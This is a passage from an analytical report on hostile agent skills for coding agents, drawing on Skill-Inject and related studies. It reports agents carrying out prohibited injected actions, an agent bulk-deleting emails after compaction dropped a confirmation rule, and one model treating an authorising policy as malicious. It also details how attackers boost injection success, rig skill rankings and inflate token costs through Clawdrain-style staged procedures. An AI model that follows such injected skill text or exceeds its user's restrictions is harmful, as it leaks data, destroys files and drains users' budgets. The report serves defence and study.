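| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
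| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 42.7% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables, which disagree with its main text. Without a policy, the text gives a range of 41% to 79%, while the table gives 8.6% to 67.6%. The table is probably right. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.0% for Sonnet 4.5 on 139 pairs from the benchmark, which is close to the table's 32.4% and well below the text's 52%.

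The two policy columns directly test the fourth premise. A model that could tell authorised steps from unauthorised ones would carry out nearly all the authorised steps and almost none of the others. No model came close to this, and the widest gap between the two rates was 29.5 percentage points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, which still carried out 45.3% of the prohibited actions.

Opus 4.5 carried out fewer actions when the policy authorised them than when the policy prohibited them. The researchers suspect that the authorising policy made the model warier, and in one run it described the policy as malicious. Other wordings did not reliably change this. The result may partly reflect how artificial the policy looked, so it doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 would ignore a real company's rules. Haiku 4.5's low rates are also hard to interpret, because without a policy it completed only 64.8% of the users'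 tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5.

Ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 carried out 46.3% of the obvious injections, compared with 32.4% of the contextual ones. One reason obvious injections succeed is that the harm may be in a script that the agent runs without opening. In a separate comparison, contextual attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% with the instruction written out in SKILL.md. For obvious attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The fourth premise is therefore accurate but incomplete, since models also carry out steps that no reasonable reading of the skill's purpose would include.

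A persistent publisher could succeed more often than a single attempt suggests. When the researchers placed each obvious injection at five different points in the skill, 66.7% of the injections worked on Sonnet 4.5 in at least one position. That test used a different subset and a different judge, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the 46.3%. Changing the user's task made no significant difference, which suggests that an attacker needn't know what the user will ask for.

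Only four of the 76 injections in the benchmark's category breakdown are denial-of-service attacks, so the benchmark provides good evidence on the backup case but very little on needless checks.

### What warnings changed

Prohibiting the action reduced the rate for ten of the eleven models in the table. The rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5% for GPT-5.2 but only from 46.0% to 42.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These warnings were more specific than most real ones because each was written for a particular injection.

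Fujinuma and colleagues compared a general warning with one that named the exact attack. The general warning, a policy of 48 security rules used for every task, lowered Sonnet 4.5's rate from 36.0% to 26.6%. The exact warning lowered it only slightly further, to 23.0%, even though it relied on information no real defender would have. Using a second model to filter the skill before the agent read it worked better than either warning.

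Translating or rewording an injection can also make it succeed where the original failed. On 43 pairs selected as especially vulnerable, the original injections succeeded in 55.8% of cases, and at least one of the original, translated or reworded versions succeeded in 81.4%. The requested action was the same in every version, so a model's refusal of one version is weak evidence that it recognises the action as harmful.

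### Newer models

All the models in the table are at least two generations of testing behind the current ones, and nobody appears to have published comparable skill-specific rates for models released since mid-2026. Results on ordinary prompt injection show large improvements. In a chart reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers have a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

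Those figures probably don't carry over to skills. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares injections whose fixed target is unrelated to the user's task to "near-target" injections, which aim for an incorrect result close to the one the user wanted. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 0.8% for fixed targets to 13.7% for near targets on a single attempt, and from 2.3% to 32.4% within three attempts. Opus 5 did better, but its rate within three attempts still rose from 1.5% to 7.5%.

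A hostile step in a skill usually resembles a near-target injection because it is close to what the user wanted, such as a backup after an edit or another check after a conversion. The gap between the two kinds of injection supports the fourth premise for current models, although the experiment did not use skills.

More direct evidence comes from *Blocking at the Boundary* (October 2026), which studies multi-step attacks on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5. It includes skills among the places where an attacker can inject text. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they could trace the attacker's intended result to the injected text, so a run that merely differed from a normal one didn't count. After human review, they kept 240 attacks on Claude Code and 239 on Codex. These totals include attacks through injection points other than skills, and they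 are not success rates because the researchers kept only attacks that succeeded.

### The objection that it is just malware

One objection is that a hostile skill is a malicious program the user chose to install, so calling it prompt injection adds nothing. That fairly describes many real skills. For instance, a user who followed ClawHavoc's setup steps by hand would have been infected without any agent.

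That suggests classing a skill as malware in the usual sense if the harm would occur without a model reading the text, and as prompt injection if it occurs only because the model follows the text. The backup skill is both, since its instruction gets the agent to run the script and the script uploads the file. Zhao and colleagues accordingly treat the skill's author as the possible attacker and the agent's instruction-following as the vulnerability.

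A conventional program does much the same thing on every machine that can run it, whereas the success rate of the contextual injections in Skill-Inject ranged from 8.6% to 67.6% depending on the model and its software. A different model or a better policy can change the outcome even if the skill stays the same. A skill can also do harm without any code of its own, by having the agent use tools it already has, so a malware scanner may have nothing to detect.

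The objection is weakest for the poisoned page, because the user installed a legitimate skill and never chose the harmful text. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide to writing them, recommends treating a skill as a software dependency and checking its instructions, scripts and links against its stated purpose. This is sensible advice whatever the attack is called, but it can't cover a page that changes after the check.

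The malware label hardly fits needless checks. They don't steal or damage anything. Each command might be appropriate once, and the only problem is that the agent repeats it.

### The description as a separate point of influence

The agent sees a skill's description in every session and uses it to decide whether to read the body. A publisher can therefore use the description to reinforce a hostile instruction or to get the agent to choose the skill.

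Skill-Inject measured the first use on three models by adding a sentence to the description to support an injection already in the body. On average, the rate at which agents carried out the injected action rose from 46.8% to 64.5% without a policy, and from 26.1% to 43.7% with a warning. The added sentence thus cancelled most of the warning's benefit. Across all conditions, the paper's table gives an increase of 14.1 points, but its text gives 10.6. The earlier PowerPoint demonstration found no difference between placing an injection in the description and placing it in the body, but it tested only one attack, did not measure rates, and did not combine the two positions.

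Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, studied how a publisher gets a skill noticed and chosen. They took 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and changed only the text of SKILL.md.

The first experiment tested discovery, the stage at which a registry ranks skills for a search. Many registries convert the query and each skill's text into lists of numbers called embeddings, then rank skills by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The researchers appended about 20 tokens to each SKILL.md, roughly 1% of the average file's length, and chose them by repeatedly testing which additions raised the similarity score. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of comparisons, by an average of 16.4%.

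The altered skills reached the top three results in 56% of cases and the top ten in 80%. The top-three result is more impressive because each skill had only about 20 competitors, so a randomly placed skill would reach the top three about 15% of the time and the top ten about half the time. When the researchers ran the same search method on two other embedding models and used the resulting text on OpenAI's, the skills reached the top ten in about 50% of cases, which is no better than chance.

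Real registries also consider popularity. The researchers approximated ClawHub's ranking of a skill *s* for a query *q* as

score(*s*, *q*) = lexical match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

When the altered versions had 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, they beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. Against newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch and 40% an hour later. Popularity therefore weakens the attack but offers limited protection where publishers can inflate download counts.

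The second experiment tested how an agent selects from the skills available to it. The researchers changed only a skill's description, adding one sentence that exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. They offered the agent the original and the altered version, which did the same thing. Four models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, each made 2,000 choices. On average they picked the altered version 77.6% of the time, against the 50% expected if the wording made no difference.

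The choice between two identical skills is unusually easy to influence because nothing else distinguishes them. Real alternatives differ in what they do, so a good match with the task might outweigh a boast. Still, the result shows that a publisher can gain an advantage without improving the skill.

An instruction to use a particular skill is prompt injection if following it goes against the user's interest. A false claim about a skill's maintenance is ordinary deception rather than prompt injection, and it would mislead a human reader in the same way. Either can lead the agent to load the body of a hostile skill into its context, where the skill's instructions take effect.

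## Documentation size and the prompt budget

A skill's text costs the user money even if it contains no hostile instructions. The cost depends more on how often the agent sends each part of the text to the model than on the size of the skill's folder.

### Three costs

The agent sends a skill's description with every call, even in sessions that never use the skill. Claude Code puts the descriptions in the definition of the tool that loads skills, according to *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025), and the agent sends tool definitions with each call, as it does the system prompt. The skill's body adds no tokens until the agent loads it. It then stays in the context, so the user pays for it again on each later call. The same is true of reference files.

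A short description can therefore cost as much as a long body. The documentation for *tokc*, a program that measures what Claude Code skills cost, compares a 150-token description sent in 200 sessions a month with a 6,000-token body used five times a month. It assumes 40 calls per session and Anthropic's usual cache prices. In each session, the description is billed as 5.15 times its length in ordinary input tokens (1.25 for writing it to the cache, plus 0.1 for each of 39 reads), which comes to 154,500 tokens a month.

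tokc counts one reading of the body per use, or 30,000 tokens a month, and reports that the description costs more. But Claude Code keeps the body in the context. If the agent loads it after the first call of each session, the body costs the equivalent of 151,500 tokens, almost as much as the description.

### What OpenClaw sends on every call

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of resource amplification on OpenClaw, states that the system prompt contains every enabled skill's SKILL.md on every call, whether or not the agent uses the skill. An earlier version of the paper made the same claim. If this were true, users would pay for the full text of every enabled skill, and a publisher could raise their costs even if the agent never chose the publisher's skill.

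According to OpenClaw's documentation, however, the skills list contains "only metadata" and the model reads the instructions on demand. This description comes from *Token Use and Costs* (2026) for version 2026.2.12, which came shortly after the version tested in the earlier paper. The later paper used version 2026.4.27, which falls between two versions with similar descriptions. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes a compact list for version 2026.3.1, and OpenClaw gave the same account for version 2026.5.7, as does the current documentation.

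Other evidence is consistent with the documentation. According to an independent code walkthrough on DEV Community, only each skill's name, description and location enter the system prompt. Dong and colleagues measured a total of 13,337 input tokens for an ordinary request on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leaves little room for many full skill bodies, although they do not report how many skills were enabled.

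The claim is therefore almost certainly wrong for a standard installation. Dong and colleagues may have been thinking of workspace files such as AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw does insert on every turn. Version 2026.5.7 limited these files by default to 12,000 characters each and 60,000 in total.

The error affects the explanation of the token counts that Dong and colleagues report, but it does not invalidate the counts, which come from usage records and do not separate out the tokens added by unused skills. The body of their hostile skill would have entered the context when the agent chose the skill, and then remained there. If the agent never chooses a hostile skill, only the skill's entry in the list takes up context, however long its body is.

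### The cost of listing fifty skills

In January 2026, when the project was still called Clawdbot, OpenClaw's *Skills (Clawdbot)* (2026) gave an exact formula for the length of the list:

characters = 195 + Σ (97 + name + description + location)

The 195 characters are a fixed introduction, and the 97 are the markup around each skill. The other terms are the lengths of the three fields. The fields can be slightly longer than in the original text because the list's XML format replaces characters such as "&" and "<" with longer codes.

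The current documentation still lists about 97 characters per skill but no longer gives the length of the fixed introduction. The formula is now approximate, though the introduction makes little difference when there are dozens of skills.

Suppose a user has 50 skills, each with 380 characters of fields. The list is 195 + 50 × 477 = 24,045 characters, or about 6,000 tokens at four characters per token. Over 40 calls, it adds 240,000 input tokens, which would cost 96 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 without caching. If the agent caches the list once and every later call reads it from the cache, the cost falls to about 8 cents.

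Four characters per token is a rough average for OpenAI-style models. Claude models split the same text into more tokens, and according to tokc, OpenAI's tokenizer undercounts them by 15–20%. If a description in the list changes during a session, the provider can reuse only the cached text before the change, and the user pays to cache the rest again.

Loading the bodies of all 50 skills, at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens each, would add 250,000 tokens to every call, about 42 times as many as the list adds. Over 40 calls, that would be 10 million tokens, which would cost $40 on Opus 5.5 without caching or $3.20 with it. The text also would not fit in a context window of 200,000 tokens.

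An agent may need only one or two of the skills. If it loads one 5,000-token body after the first call, that body adds 195,000 tokens over the remaining 39 calls. One skill in use can therefore add nearly as many tokens as listing all 50.

OpenClaw version 2026.5.7 left the skill list out of prompts for sub-agents, which are helper agents that handle part of a task. A skill's author can also mark the skill so that only the user can call it, which keeps it out of the model's normal prompt.

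### Limits on individual skills

Agents don't necessarily enforce the Agent Skills specification's limit of 1,024 characters on a description. The OpenClaw code change *fix(skills): guard against skills prompt bloat* includes a test with 25 skills whose descriptions are 5,000 characters long. OpenClaw shortens the list of skills but doesn't reject them for exceeding the limit.

The same change made OpenClaw skip any SKILL.md larger than 256,000 bytes, which is about 64,000 tokens of English text and almost 13 times the recommended maximum for a body. This limit blocks enormous files but still allows a skill to use tens of thousands of tokens.

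OpenClaw now splits a skill body that is too long for one tool result. The model receives the first lines and instructions for reading the next part, so a long body adds tool calls as well as text. Codex refuses to load a skill through OpenClaw if the text exceeds its limit on tool output for that turn. For skills installed on the user's own machine, OpenClaw caps each reference file read through its skill-reading tool at 256 KiB, or roughly 65,000 tokens.

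OpenClaw sets tighter limits on skills that its agents propose themselves. Its *Skills config* caps their descriptions at 160 bytes, because descriptions appear in listings, and caps their bodies at 40,000 bytes by default. A public skill's description can be more than six times as long and still follow the specification.

Claude Code has a separate setting that limits the length of each skill description in its list. According to tokc, Claude Code cuts off longer text and adds an ellipsis. The limit covers the description and an optional field on when to use the skill. An author who puts the conditions for using a skill at the end may lose them without noticing.

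### When the list is too long

Both agents also limit the list as a whole. This protects the user's prompt budget, but one skill's description can take space from another's. OpenClaw has changed its rule at least twice. In July 2026, it removed descriptions before removing any skills, and it now tries to keep shortened descriptions. The Claude Code figures come from tokc and are based on an installed copy of the program.

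| Agent | Limit on the list | What happens when it is exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, when it introduced the limit | 30,000 characters by default | Skills at the end disappear from the list |
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Set in the configuration | Descriptions disappear first, then skills at the end |
| OpenClaw, current version | Set in the configuration | Names and locations take priority, and shortened descriptions fill any space left |
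| Claude Code | 8,000 characters for a 200,000-token window, 40,000 for a million tokens | A skill that does not fit keeps its name but loses its description |

Under OpenClaw's original rule, a few long descriptions could hide other skills completely. The 50 skills in the example use 24,045 of the 30,000 characters. If the user adds two skills with 5,000 characters of fields each, and both come early in the list, the total rises to 34,239 characters and OpenClaw drops the last nine skills. The user would see fewer skills in use but might not connect this with the two new ones. OpenClaw did add a note to the prompt that it had shortened the list.

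The current rule is safer because a skill normally keeps its name and location, though a name alone may not show what the skill does. If the user has enabled the search tool, the agent can also look for skills missing from the list, but this only helps if the agent runs a search.

Claude Code gives priority to skills that the user calls often. Tokc reports that it ranks them by this score, where *d* is the number of days since the last use:

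score = number of uses × max(0.5^(*d*/7), 0.1)

A skill's score starts at its number of uses and halves with each week of disuse, down to a minimum of a tenth of that number. A skill used forty times, most recently two weeks ago, scores 10, while one used twice today scores 2. Claude Code works down the ranking and keeps each description that fits in the remaining space, so it may keep a short description after leaving out a longer one ranked higher. Anthropic's built-in skills are not ranked, and their descriptions are allotted space first.

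This makes crowding harder for a new hostile skill, because its score starts at zero and its description is among the first to be dropped. An established skill can do it more easily, since an update that lengthens its description can displace the descriptions of skills the user calls less often. The limit on individual descriptions restricts how much space any one skill can take.

The available space can also change even if the skills stay the same. A million-token window has room for 40,000 characters, but tokc warns that Claude Code returns to a 200,000-token window if the user's credits for the longer one run out. A list as long as the one in the example would fit before the switch but be three times the allowed length afterward.

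Losing a description can influence which skill the agent chooses. If the agent sees only the name of a company's own invoice-checking skill but a full description of a public skill for the same job, it has more reason to pick the public one. Saha and colleagues found that adding a single sentence could sway the choice between otherwise identical skills. A missing description might well have a similar effect, but their experiment did not test that.

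### How long skills are

Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to each SKILL.md, roughly 1% of the average file, which implies that the files averaged about 2,000 tokens. They chose top-ranked skills, so this is a rough estimate of the length of popular skills and doesn't represent all of ClawHub.

The 29 skills in an example from tokc's documentation average 96 tokens of listed metadata, about 3,400 tokens in the body and about 10,000 in supporting files. The largest has a body of 5,415 tokens, slightly above the recommended maximum. Together, the skills take up 10,577 characters in the list, so six lose their descriptions under the 8,000-character limit.

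These figures measure token use, not whether longer skills work better. A longer body could offset its extra tokens by preventing mistakes, but only if the agent needs the instructions. In the 40-call session above, 5,000 extra tokens of instructions add 195,000 input tokens. If an average call carries 50,000 tokens, the longer body would have to save the agent about four calls to offset that increase.

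### Careless and hostile length

Much unnecessary text is added innocently. An author may paste a whole manual into SKILL.md because that is easier than deciding which parts the agent needs. Tokc checks for repeated lines, filler phrases and large tables that could move from the body to a reference file. It also flags HTML comments, which a reviewer can't see on the rendered page but the model still reads and the user pays for.

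Adding text is hostile when the publisher does it to increase the user's costs or to crowd out other skills. The text may not reveal the motive, since a pasted manual uses the same number of tokens whatever the publisher intended. A long passage unrelated to the skill's purpose is more suspicious, as is an update that greatly lengthens a description without adding any new function.

How much a publisher can gain from length alone depends on the job. In the earlier example, fetching a headline took three calls and 10,500 input tokens with an honest skill whose body was about 1,000 tokens. A 5,000-token body would raise the total to about 18,500, an amplification factor of 1.8 for input tokens. A 64,000-token body, loaded in one read, would raise it to about 136,500, a factor of 13.

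In a longer job, the same text has a smaller relative effect. Forty calls averaging 50,000 tokens use 2 million input tokens. The 64,000-token body would add about 2.5 million, making the total about 2.2 times as large. Caching would reduce the extra cost in both cases.

A body that large is also easy to detect, because anyone can check a file's size before installing the skill. A publisher who stays within the recommended length avoids detection by that check but increases resource use much less, and can increase it further only by getting the agent to take extra steps.

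## Verbose outputs and context growth

A skill with a short SKILL.md can still fill the context with the output of its scripts and tools. A script that fetches headlines might return one title or the whole page, including menus and advertisements. Checking file sizes before installation won't reveal this, because the output doesn't exist until the script runs.

### Paying for one result many times

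Suppose a session makes *n* calls to the model. Each call carries a fixed prompt of *P* tokens, made up of the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's request. Each call also adds *d* tokens to the history: the tool call, its result and, on recent Claude models, the reasoning that came before it. The first call carries *P* tokens, the second *P* + *d*, the third *P* + 2*d*, and so on up to *P* + (*n* − 1)*d*. The sum is:

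total input = *nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

If the fixed prompt is 20,000 tokens long and each of 20 calls adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 780,000 tokens in total, 400,000 from the prompt and 380,000 from the history. The history is only 38,000 tokens long by the last call, but the model has read each of those tokens ten times on average.

Suppose a skill's script returns an extra 10,000 tokens after the second call. The model reads them 18 times, on calls 3 to 20, which adds 180,000 tokens. The total rises to 960,000, an amplification factor of 1.23 for input tokens. If the same output arrived after call 18, the model would read it only twice, adding 20,000 tokens. A verbose skill therefore adds the most input tokens when the agent uses it early in a long session.

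The number of calls matters even more than the length of one result. Forty calls at 2,000 tokens each use 2.36 million input tokens, three times as many as twenty calls. If the results stay the same length, the context grows linearly, by *d* tokens per call, and only the running total of input grows with the square of the number of calls. Dong and colleagues describe the effect of verbose results as "superlinear context growth", which isn't quite right in this case. A user who watches only the size of the context could easily miss the growth in total input. In the example, the context never exceeds 68,000 tokens, even with the extra result.

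### What caching changes

If the first reading of the extra result is billed at the normal price and each of the other 17 at a tenth of that, the result costs as much as 10,000 + 17 × 1,000 = 27,000 ordinary input tokens. Actual prices differ slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 1.25 times the normal price to store text for the shortest period they offer, and on several of their newest models a cached reading costs less than a tenth of the normal price.

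| Models | First reading | Each later reading | Cost of the extra result, in ordinary input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without caching | 1 | 1 | 180,000 |
| Most Claude models, and most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 29,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1.25 | 0.05 | 21,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 16,750 |

On Opus 5.5, the extra result costs 72 cents without caching and about 8 cents with it. Caching also reduces the input cost of the original 20 calls from $3.12 to 43 cents. The extra result therefore raises that cost by 23% without caching and by 19% with it, so caching barely changes the amplification factor.

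These prices apply only while the text is still in the cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the standard lifetime is five minutes, renewed free at each use. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so they include the time the model takes to answer. If an answer takes four minutes, the next request must start within about one minute. A slow script can use up that time, and the next call then has to store the whole context again. On Opus 5.5, storing text costs 25 times as much as reading it from the cache. For a context of 68,000 tokens, that is 34 cents instead of just over one cent.

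Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache lifetime at twice the normal input price. OpenAI's recent models keep cached text for at least 30 minutes by default, or for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times the normal price. A pause that empties Anthropic's cache may therefore have no effect on OpenAI's.

On Claude Haiku 5.5, one long result can also raise the price of everything else. A higher rate applies above 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens both count towards that threshold and become five times as expensive beyond it. If a session has reached 95,000 tokens and a script adds 10,000, the context grows by about 11%, but reading it costs about 5.5 times as much on each later call.

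### Truncation and clearing

The simplest remedy is to shorten a result before it enters the context. Anthropic's web fetch tool, for example, has an optional limit on the number of tokens it returns. Cutting the extra result from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 would reduce the addition from 180,000 tokens to 36,000. This would not affect the cache, because the model has never seen the missing part. But the missing part may contain the answer, and the agent then needs another call to get it.

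Clearing removes tool results that the model has already read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that, by default, starts at 100,000 input tokens, keeps the three most recent tool results and replaces older ones with a note that they were removed. The developer has to turn it on, and it would do nothing in the 20-call example because the context never reaches the threshold. It also keeps the tool calls by default, so any long arguments the model wrote remain in the history.

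Clearing also costs money because it changes text near the start of the prompt, and the provider can't reuse the cache beyond that point. Suppose clearing removes 50,000 tokens of old results and leaves 50,000 tokens after the change. On Opus 5.5, the next call has to store the remaining text at 1.25 times the normal price instead of reading it from the cache at a twentieth. Each call saves a twentieth of the normal price of the removed text, so it takes 24 calls to recover the expense. On a model that charges a tenth for cached reads, it takes 12. Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear, so that the feature doesn't break the cache for a small saving.

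OpenClaw has an optional setting that avoids most of this expense by waiting until the cache has expired before removing results. The next call has to store the context again anyway, and the removal leaves less to store. OpenClaw never removes results from the last three turns or any ordinary conversation. For users who connect directly to Anthropic with an API key, OpenClaw now uses Anthropic's own clearing feature instead.

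### What compaction can lose

Compaction replaces the whole conversation with a summary. In Anthropic's software development kits, the default threshold for compaction is 100,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, a history of more than 50 exchanges shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the context then starts growing again. Producing the summary requires an extra model call that reads the full context, and the shortened conversation has to be cached again.

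It can also start too early when an agent uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, because the software may count text that the tool reread internally as part of the conversation. In one documented example, the software counts 334,400 tokens when the real context may be only 63,000.

Anthropic advises against this kind of compaction for tasks that depend on precise early details or on the exact state of many variables. The summary may include only an approximate version of an invoice total or file path, or omit it entirely. Compaction can also remove restrictions. Dong and colleagues cite a February 2026 Business Insider article about Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent began deleting emails in bulk after compaction dropped an instruction to ask for confirmation. She had to stop it manually. Their account doesn't attribute the failure to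 a hostile skill.

Dong and colleagues argue that a publisher could cause the same loss on purpose. The skill would fill the context with verbose output to trigger compaction sooner, then wait to take forbidden or expensive steps until the summary had removed the user's restrictions. They do not report testing this design. Whether it worked would depend on where the user had put the restriction. Compaction replaces the conversation, but OpenClaw reinserts workspace files such as AGENTS.md on every run, so a rule written there should survive.

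### Effects on later, unrelated work

Suppose a user asks for the headlines in the morning and has the agent check invoices in the same session that afternoon. Every afternoon call still includes the news page in its context. An amplification factor measured only on the headline job would leave out that cost, and a user reading the bill would probably attribute it to the invoice check.

The news page can also displace more useful text. Anthropic's clearing feature removes the oldest results first, whichever skill produced them. If a verbose skill pushes the context past 100,000 tokens, the agent may lose an invoice it read ten calls earlier and have to open it again. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, but must know in advance which results will matter.

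It is harder to establish whether the leftover text also makes the model less accurate. *Context editing* states that irrelevant content "degrades model focus", but gives no data. In Anthropic's own 2025 tests, clearing old results improved performance by 29% on an internal set of complex search tasks. Adding a memory tool, which lets the agent save notes outside the context, brought the improvement to 39%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have run out of context.

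The 84% figure is plausible for a session of that length. If the 20-call example ran for 100 calls, it would use 11.9 million input tokens, and the repeated history would account for 83% of them. The last call would carry 218,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window. In the original 20 calls, the history makes up only 49% of the input, so clearing could save at most 49%.

The accuracy result is weaker evidence. It comes from the company that sells the feature and was measured on models that Anthropic has since replaced. It also doesn't establish whether old results distract the model or agents do better when they have space to continue. A direct test would give the same agent the same later task with and without an irrelevant result in its history, keeping both contexts well below the limit.

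### Scheduled runs

OpenClaw can also work while nobody is using it. A cron job runs a task at set times, and a heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals to check for work. By default, OpenClaw sends a heartbeat every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who log in to Anthropic with an account instead of an API key.

A scheduled job that uses a verbose skill costs more on every run. Even a skill used only once can make later heartbeats more expensive if they run in the user's main session and carry its history. The 10,000-token result from the example would then add 480,000 input tokens a day over 48 heartbeats, even if each made only one call. Heartbeats are half an hour apart and Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes, so each heartbeat would have to store the result again. On Opus 5.5 that comes to $2.40 a day, compared with 8 cents during the original session. Clearing or compaction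 would end the expense if the session was long enough to trigger it.

OpenClaw's documentation from February 2026 suggests instead using the heartbeat to keep the cache from expiring. With a one-hour cache and a heartbeat every 55 minutes, each run reads the context from the cache, so the user still pays for the history but at the lower price.

Starting each heartbeat in a new session removes the history altogether. The OpenClaw contributor George Zhang (2026) added this as an optional setting in March and estimated that it reduces a heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. A second option also leaves out most workspace files, which saves more tokens but is less safe, because a rule that the user wrote in AGENTS.md to protect it from compaction would no longer reach the heartbeat.

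### The overnight case

Dong and colleagues report that misconfigured automations, with no malicious skill involved, have used 5.7 million tokens overnight. They give the source as "existing OpenClaw community issues" but don't cite a particular one, so the figure is unconfirmed. Two better-described cases suggest it is at least realistic.

Notebookcheck relays a user's post on X about a heartbeat that sent 120,000 tokens of context each time it checked for pending tasks. It made about 25 requests overnight at roughly 75 cents each, for a total of about 3 million tokens and almost $19. Anthropic charged 75 cents to store 120,000 tokens in the five-minute cache on the Opus models of early 2026, so the price per request is consistent with the cache having expired before every check.

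The second case comes from a personal blog post, *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*. The blogger had told the agent to be proactive, so at 02:47 a heartbeat led it to look for work. It read memory files, checked the weather and reorganised its notes. Another standing instruction required it to check the session's status after every response and archive material once the context passed 200,000 tokens. Both steps added text to the context, which led to further checks and archiving. By 05:24 the agent had produced 21 responses and used 2.4 million tokens. At that rate, it would have reached 5.7 million in a little over six hours.

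The second user's bill was only $1.29, which works out to about a twelfth of the first user's price per token. Frequent calls may have kept the cache from expiring, or the second user may have used a cheaper model. At the prices in these two cases, the 5.7 million tokens could have cost from about $3 to $36. Dong and colleagues do not say which model was involved.

A hostile skill could cause the same kind of waste, but neither case includes a measurement of one, and Dong and colleagues leave the cost of scheduled attacks to future work. They also claim that a scheduled attack would run with "zero observability" because scheduled jobs show the user nothing. That is true of the chat window, but OpenClaw keeps session logs and can produce a usage summary from them. For users who log in with an account, the summary shows only token counts, not dollar amounts. Without a spending limit, even a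 user who checks the summary every morning discovers the waste only after the tokens have been used.

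## Multi-step procedures written into skills

A skill's script can also withhold its result. Many legitimate services require a program to work in stages, such as logging in, requesting a report and checking back until the report is ready. A hostile skill that fetches headlines could imitate this by withholding a headline it already has until the agent completes several rounds of an invented check. The user would get the right headline but pay for every round, and the model would normally reread the whole context each time.

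### A hostile tool server

The idea comes from a tool-server attack that researchers published in January 2026. The attacker runs an MCP server and changes only the text the model sees, such as the descriptions of a tool's arguments and the messages it returns. The tool keeps its name and eventually gives the correct result, but the model first has to call it several times and write out a long list of numbers each time. The server requests the next round if the list is complete, or the same round again if the model abbreviated it.

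The wording came from an automated search that made one small edit at a time, tested whether the model then went through the rounds in order and wrote complete lists, and continued from the edits that worked best. On ToolBench, a benchmark of requests that require tools, the search raised the attack's success rate against Qwen-3-32B from 51.3% with a hand-written text to 80.5%. Output rose from 37,425 tokens to 65,273. Qwen normally wrote 638 tokens, so even the hand-written text multiplied its output by about 59.

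The researchers tested six models on two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. The attack succeeded in 76.3% to 96.2% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Models wrote between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens under attack, compared with 87 to 1,298 normally, giving amplification factors of 65 to 658. The 658 figure excludes input tokens, although the researchers present it as an increase in cost per request.

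The range of factors, from 65 to 658, reflects how briefly each model answers without the attack more than how much it writes under attack. Across the twelve results, the longest normal output is 15 times the shortest, while the longest attacked output is less than 1.6 times the shortest. Mistral-Large on BFCL had the highest factor, 658, even though it wrote the fewest tokens under attack (57,255), because it normally needed only 87. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, 90,298 tokens, but its factor was 95 because it normally wrote 950.

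The absolute figures are still large, and the harm extends beyond one user's bill for anyone who hosts a model. Energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. Other jobs on the same machine ran at about half their normal speed because the long sessions took up memory those jobs needed.

All of the experiments ran in a simulator where the tools returned placeholder data. The tests included only requests that needed a single tool, and excluded those for which a model often failed to call it, so the results apply to an agent that has already chosen the hostile server. With only one tool available, the model had to write out the list itself. An agent on a real computer usually has a shell, where one short command can print thousands of numbers.

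### How Clawdrain works

Clawdrain, the attack by Dong and colleagues, moves the procedure into an OpenClaw skill. SKILL.md describes the procedure, and a script in the skill's folder enforces it. Each time the agent runs the script, it must supply the number of the current stage and a complete list of numbers. The script then returns one of three states:

| State | When the script returns it | What happens next |
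|---|---|---|
| Progress | The list is complete, but stages remain | The agent moves to the next stage and supplies another list |
| Repair | The list is abbreviated, out of order or the wrong length | The agent repeats the same stage |
| Final | The list for the last stage is complete | The script releases the real result |

The amount of work depends on the length of the list, *L*, and the number of stages, *T*. An agent that writes out every list must produce at least *L* × *T* numbers before it gets the result. The mildest of the three settings tested has a list of 50 numbers and two stages, so the minimum is 100 numbers. The middle setting has 1,000 numbers and three stages, for a minimum of 3,000, and the most demanding has 2,000 numbers and five stages, for a minimum of 10,000.

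These are minimums for a successful run. The procedure sets no maximum, because a repair can follow any attempt and doesn't bring the agent closer to finishing.

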